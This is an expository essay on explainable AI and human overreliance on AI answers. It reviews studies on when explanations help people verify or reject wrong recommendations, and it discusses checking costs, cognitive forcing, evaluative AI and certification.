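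The cause of an answer can matter even when the answer is right. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant who would have defaulted, but would have approved the same application from a different postcode. If the officer checked only the outcome, the recommendation would look correct, and the officer would not learn that the bank is refusing people because of where they live.

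## What lets people check an answer

An explanation can contain everything needed to expose a mistake, but it won't help someone who accepts it without checking. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study accepted most wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves. Researchers have proposed three reasons why explanations make people agree, and each suggests a different remedy.

### Why explanations persuade

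The content of an explanation affects trust at least sometimes, since Park and colleagues' participants trusted a system less when its reasoning contained contradictions or inventions. This counts against the simplest account, which is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If presence were all that mattered, neither the content nor how easily people can check it would make a difference. Some support for that account comes from a 2019 study in which Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations, which contained no useful information. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that people trusted these about as much as genuine explanations, but this result concerns trust, not reliance.

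Another account is that explanations give people an illusion of understanding, which Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied in explainable AI. Someone who feels she has grasped how a loan model works may see no reason to look further. If this account is right, explanations would raise confidence more than accuracy, as they did when Hong and Roth asked people to predict GPT-4's answers. People who felt they understood would also agree more often without being right more often, as He and colleagues found with loan applications. That finding is a correlation, though, and people may say they understood an explanation because they already agreed with it.

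Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose a third account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and often decide it isn't worth the effort. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, checking an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading question required reading nearly as carefully as answering the question without help. If this account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task, and people should check more when more is at stake.

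They tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's prediction. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher price on an explanation when it was easier to understand and when the maze was harder.

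These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an explanation persuades people just by being present, because the easy and hard mazes both had one. Mazes leave little room for an illusion of understanding, since a line either passes through a wall or doesn't, so the results don't rule out such an illusion in other tasks.

### When a check is worth the effort

A simple version of the cost account is that a person should check an answer when

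**chance of error × chance the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking.**

Suppose an office worker uses a language model to fill in expense claims. One claim in ten contains a mistake, a mistake costs her $20, and adding up the receipts herself would reveal 80% of the mistakes. A check is then worth 10% × 80% × $20 = $1.60 on average. If checking takes $2 worth of her time and effort, she is right to skip it, even though some mistakes will get through.

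Now suppose the model explains each claim by listing every receipt next to its amount, which halves the effort of checking. The check costs $1 and is worth making. But an explanation can affect the other terms too:

| | Chance of error, as she sees it | Chance the check finds it | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | 80% | $1.60 | $2 | No |
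| Explanation halves the effort | 10% | 80% | $1.60 | $1 | Yes |
| Explanation also makes errors seem half as likely | 5% | 80% | $0.80 | $1 | No |
| Explanation halves the effort but hides half the detectable errors | 10% | 40% | $0.80 | $1 | Yes, if she doesn't realise |

The formula shows that the three accounts can all be partly true. If people take an explanation as a sign of competence, they will think an error is less likely, which can cancel the benefit of an easier check. If the explanation gives them an illusion of understanding, they may overestimate how much their check would find, or believe they have already checked the answer by reading the explanation.

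The formula also predicts that people will check less as systems improve. Even with the helpful explanation, a check stops being worthwhile once fewer than 6.25% of claims contain a mistake. The formula counts only the loss to the person who does the checking. A bank officer who wrongly refuses a good applicant may never find out, and most of the loss falls on the applicant, so an explanation that made checking easier might still not make it worthwhile for the officer.

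The formula assumes that someone who finds an error can correct it, which isn't always true. It also leaves out the possibility that a check will lead someone to reject a correct answer.

### Answers that can be verified

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its main example is also a maze. If an AI's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights a path, she can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes the AI got wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is the weaker solver.

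A mathematical proof can take years to find, but a reader can check it line by line. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may be very slow to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection in turn.

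Suppose a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis and highlights her age and fast heart rate. Her doctor can confirm both facts, but they don't establish that she will develop sepsis. Most feature attributions describe what influenced the model but leave the user to judge whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld consider the faithfulness of an explanation "largely irrelevant" for checking an answer. For example, a highlighted path through a maze is just as useful if the program found it by luck.

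They support the thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They classify 24 of these as cases where the explanation did not allow verification. In 21 of the 24, people and AI together did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the other three, the combination did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In all five results where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone.

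The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. An explanation can easily seem checkable once we know that people checked it successfully. Also, four of the five successes came from question answering, so something else about those tasks may have helped.

The bicycle-rental experiment is a hard case for the thesis. Nobody could verify the predicted number of rentals, but the charts exposed implausible patterns in the model, which may have helped participants improve on its predictions. Fok and Weld accept that, at best, an attribution can expose reasoning so odd that the user disregards the advice. The thesis is too strong if this doesn't count as verification, and close to a truism if it does, because any explanation that helped someone spot an error would then count.

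Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. This suggests a more defensible version of the thesis, that an explanation helps to the extent that it contains something the user can test against what she knows or can look up. How the designer writes the explanation would then matter as well as the task. Fok and Weld classify Bansal and colleagues' arguments for one answer to a law school admission question as unverifiable. Cohen and colleagues' participants answered similar questions using notes on all four options, and did better than the AI.

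Loan decisions are more like the sepsis case than the maze. No explanation can show a loan officer today whether an applicant will default next year. But the officer can check claims about the applicant's current record, such as whether they missed two payments, and this would catch a recommendation based on someone else's credit record.

### What people do when nobody asks them to check

People don't always check an answer, even when they can. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. They could find the mistake in a few seconds, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1, which is only 90 cents more.

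In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles. Two-thirds could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. People chose to consult it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

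The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Without an assistant, people got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy rose to 71.0% on puzzles where the assistant was set to be right and fell to 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which people never consulted it. Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Every answer the assistant gave came with a rationale, so the experiment cannot show how much the rationales contributed.

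Another of the experiments tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Incentive and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

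People given the reward and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often and accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. The theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit predicts this, since the reward made checking more worthwhile and the feedback showed that the assistant made mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback. People still followed wrong advice more than half the time, although checking it would have taken little effort.

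The remaining experiment fits less well with the idea that people check less when checking is harder. A 30-second limit should make checking harder, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). They also followed right advice less often with the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%). Some may have run out of time before they could enter any answer, which would hide an increase in uncritical acceptance.

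In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that gave them some plausible misinformation. People whose final work contained more of the misinformation tended to skip the task description and paste in whole sections of text, while those whose work contained less tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted. Some people in the first group hesitated over a false claim, but their only check was to ask the same chatbot a follow-up question, and they then accepted the claim.

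Biswas and Lin found that answers in real conversations contained little that would help people check them. Of the answers they studied, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small audit, about two-thirds of the detected appeals were genuine. Correcting for this would still leave about 16 answers with an appeal to authority for every one with a web address. The released records may also lack links that users saw at the time.

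Users' scepticism was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the first request was for technical help (14.0%) than for writing (5.2%). The effort of checking may explain the difference, since a person can run a piece of code and see it fail but can't test a paragraph of prose as easily.

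### Making people think first

If people skip checks because accepting an answer is easier, designers can make accepting it harder. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested **cognitive forcing functions**, which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. Their 199 participants made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing only the recommendation and an explanation.

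According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures also made people less likely to accept the AI's correct recommendations, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs. The measures mainly helped people high in "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least encouragement to check.

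Deciding first changes the terms of the formula, because an officer who has already assessed an applicant herself has done most of the work of checking and only has to compare two answers. Doing this for every application takes a lot of time and removes much of the reason for having a model. Liao and Sundar's verification button also interrupts people, but it takes less of their time.

### Evidence without a recommendation

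Tim Miller, who had surveyed the research on how people explain things to each other, proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In what he calls **evaluative AI**, systems would help people test their own ideas instead of recommending an answer and then justifying it. If the officer suggested that an applicant would repay, the system would show her the evidence for and against this without recommending a decision. It could then do the same for the possibility of default.

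One way to measure such evidence is its weight, which compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

**Weight of evidence = log (chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the fact if it is false).**

Suppose 30% of borrowers who defaulted had missed two card payments, compared with 10% of those who repaid. The ratio is 3, so the weight is positive and the missed payments are evidence for default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers had been in the same job for ten years, the ratio is one half, so the weight is negative and ten years in the same job is evidence against default.

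Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system based on this measure in *Towards the New XAI*. People using it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than with a system that gave recommendations or one that gave only explanations. They also rejected correct information from the AI slightly more often than people who received recommendations. This is good evidence for the proposal, because accuracy improved even though people relied on the AI less. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations gave a less clear result, but they came with the AI's answer.

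Evaluative AI gives users no recommendation to accept, though a hurried user can still go with whichever side has more evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations, but suggests that the effort is worthwhile for important decisions when an expert has time to explore the options. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better when people must make decisions at scale. If the system is much more accurate than its users, withholding its recommendation will also lead some of them to make worse decisions.

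### Pointing to the evidence

A less drastic approach is to keep the recommendation and make its support easier to inspect. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a trivia competition between teams of experienced players and AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep or change its answer. The competition included 23 players and 16 agents, which outside developers had built in different ways.

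The teams used this help well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have scored 77.6%. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When the agents disagreed, the teams' rate of correct choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The team members were experts who had already committed to an answer, cared about winning and saw how each agent performed, so they had many advantages that participants in other experiments lacked.

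When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players can immediately compare a cited clue with the question, so this result fits the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways or had easier questions. Explanations also seem to have played a small part overall. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed only 4.4% of revised answers to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between AI agents.

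Gor and colleagues also compared the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer with those that predicted whether teams would follow it. The best predictors of correctness were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Teams were more influenced by quotations and by wording that closely resembled the question. Citing evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and influence. A designer who added quotations without improving the reasoning could therefore make an agent more persuasive but no more accurate.

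Kim and colleagues' links to sources sometimes helped people reject wrong answers, but readers still have to find the relevant passage themselves. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool that does some of this work. It divides a language model's answer into claims and matches each to evidence in the source papers. It then marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

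In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited 300-word drafts that a language model had written about four papers on exploring Mars. Each participant did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that showed passages from the sources. The study measured reliance by how much of the draft survived, on a scale where 1 meant no changes.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
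|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail made people more suspicious of the language model, but they didn't rewrite more of its text. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes for each task, the system responded slowly, and some found the screen cluttered. One said the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. In terms of the formula, the tool raised people's estimate of the chance of error, but acting on their doubts still took too much effort.

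This result is less discouraging than it looks because the experiment measured reliance by counting changed words. By that measure, someone who corrected only one serious false claim would seem to rely on the draft much more than someone who rephrased every sentence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not report whether the final texts contained fewer errors. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who couldn't use the tool properly because the system was slow. The experiment does show that lower trust need not lead to more editing.

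### Should designers give up on explanation?

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, think the field should stop trying to calibrate trust through explanations. Their position paper lists five false assumptions of explainable AI, and the fifth is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They criticise explanations added afterwards to a complex model, not models simple enough to understand directly. They cite the placebo result, Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and a study of 457 clinicians. In that study, a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it gave explanations, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

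They also argue that such explanations are self-defeating. If a simple model described a complex one completely and faithfully, people could use the simple model instead. If it didn't, they would need a further model to explain how the two differ, and so on without end. But an explanation doesn't have to be complete to let people check an answer. A highlighted path leaves out most of how a program solved a maze, yet people can see whether the path crosses a wall without a second explanation.

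Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test AI systems and certify what they do well, in place of explanations for users. They compare these systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Patients rely on the trials and on their doctors, and reading about the drug's chemistry would make few of them safer.

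The comparison works well for decisions that users can't verify, and certification would spare them from having to audit the system themselves. But a certificate describes how a system performs across many cases, and the officer has to decide a single case. Medicine labels partly address this problem by listing who should not take the drug. A certificate could likewise include a warning that a loan model performs poorly for self-employed applicants, if its testers had tested that group separately.

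The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Afroogh and colleagues draw. Explanations often fail to calibrate reliance when designers only place them next to an answer. They did better in the harder mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where the explanations made answers easy to check. Le and colleagues improved decisions by presenting evidence without a recommendation. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend prompts such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?", which in practice puts them close to researchers who want to redesign explanations so that people can verify answers.

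Certification and checkable explanations also address different parts of the officer's problem. A warning about self-employed applicants shows her when a check is worth the effort. For one of those applicants, a link to the relevant line of a tax return would let her confirm in seconds the income the recommendation is based on. Even if the figure is correct, she still has to judge for herself whether the applicant will repay.
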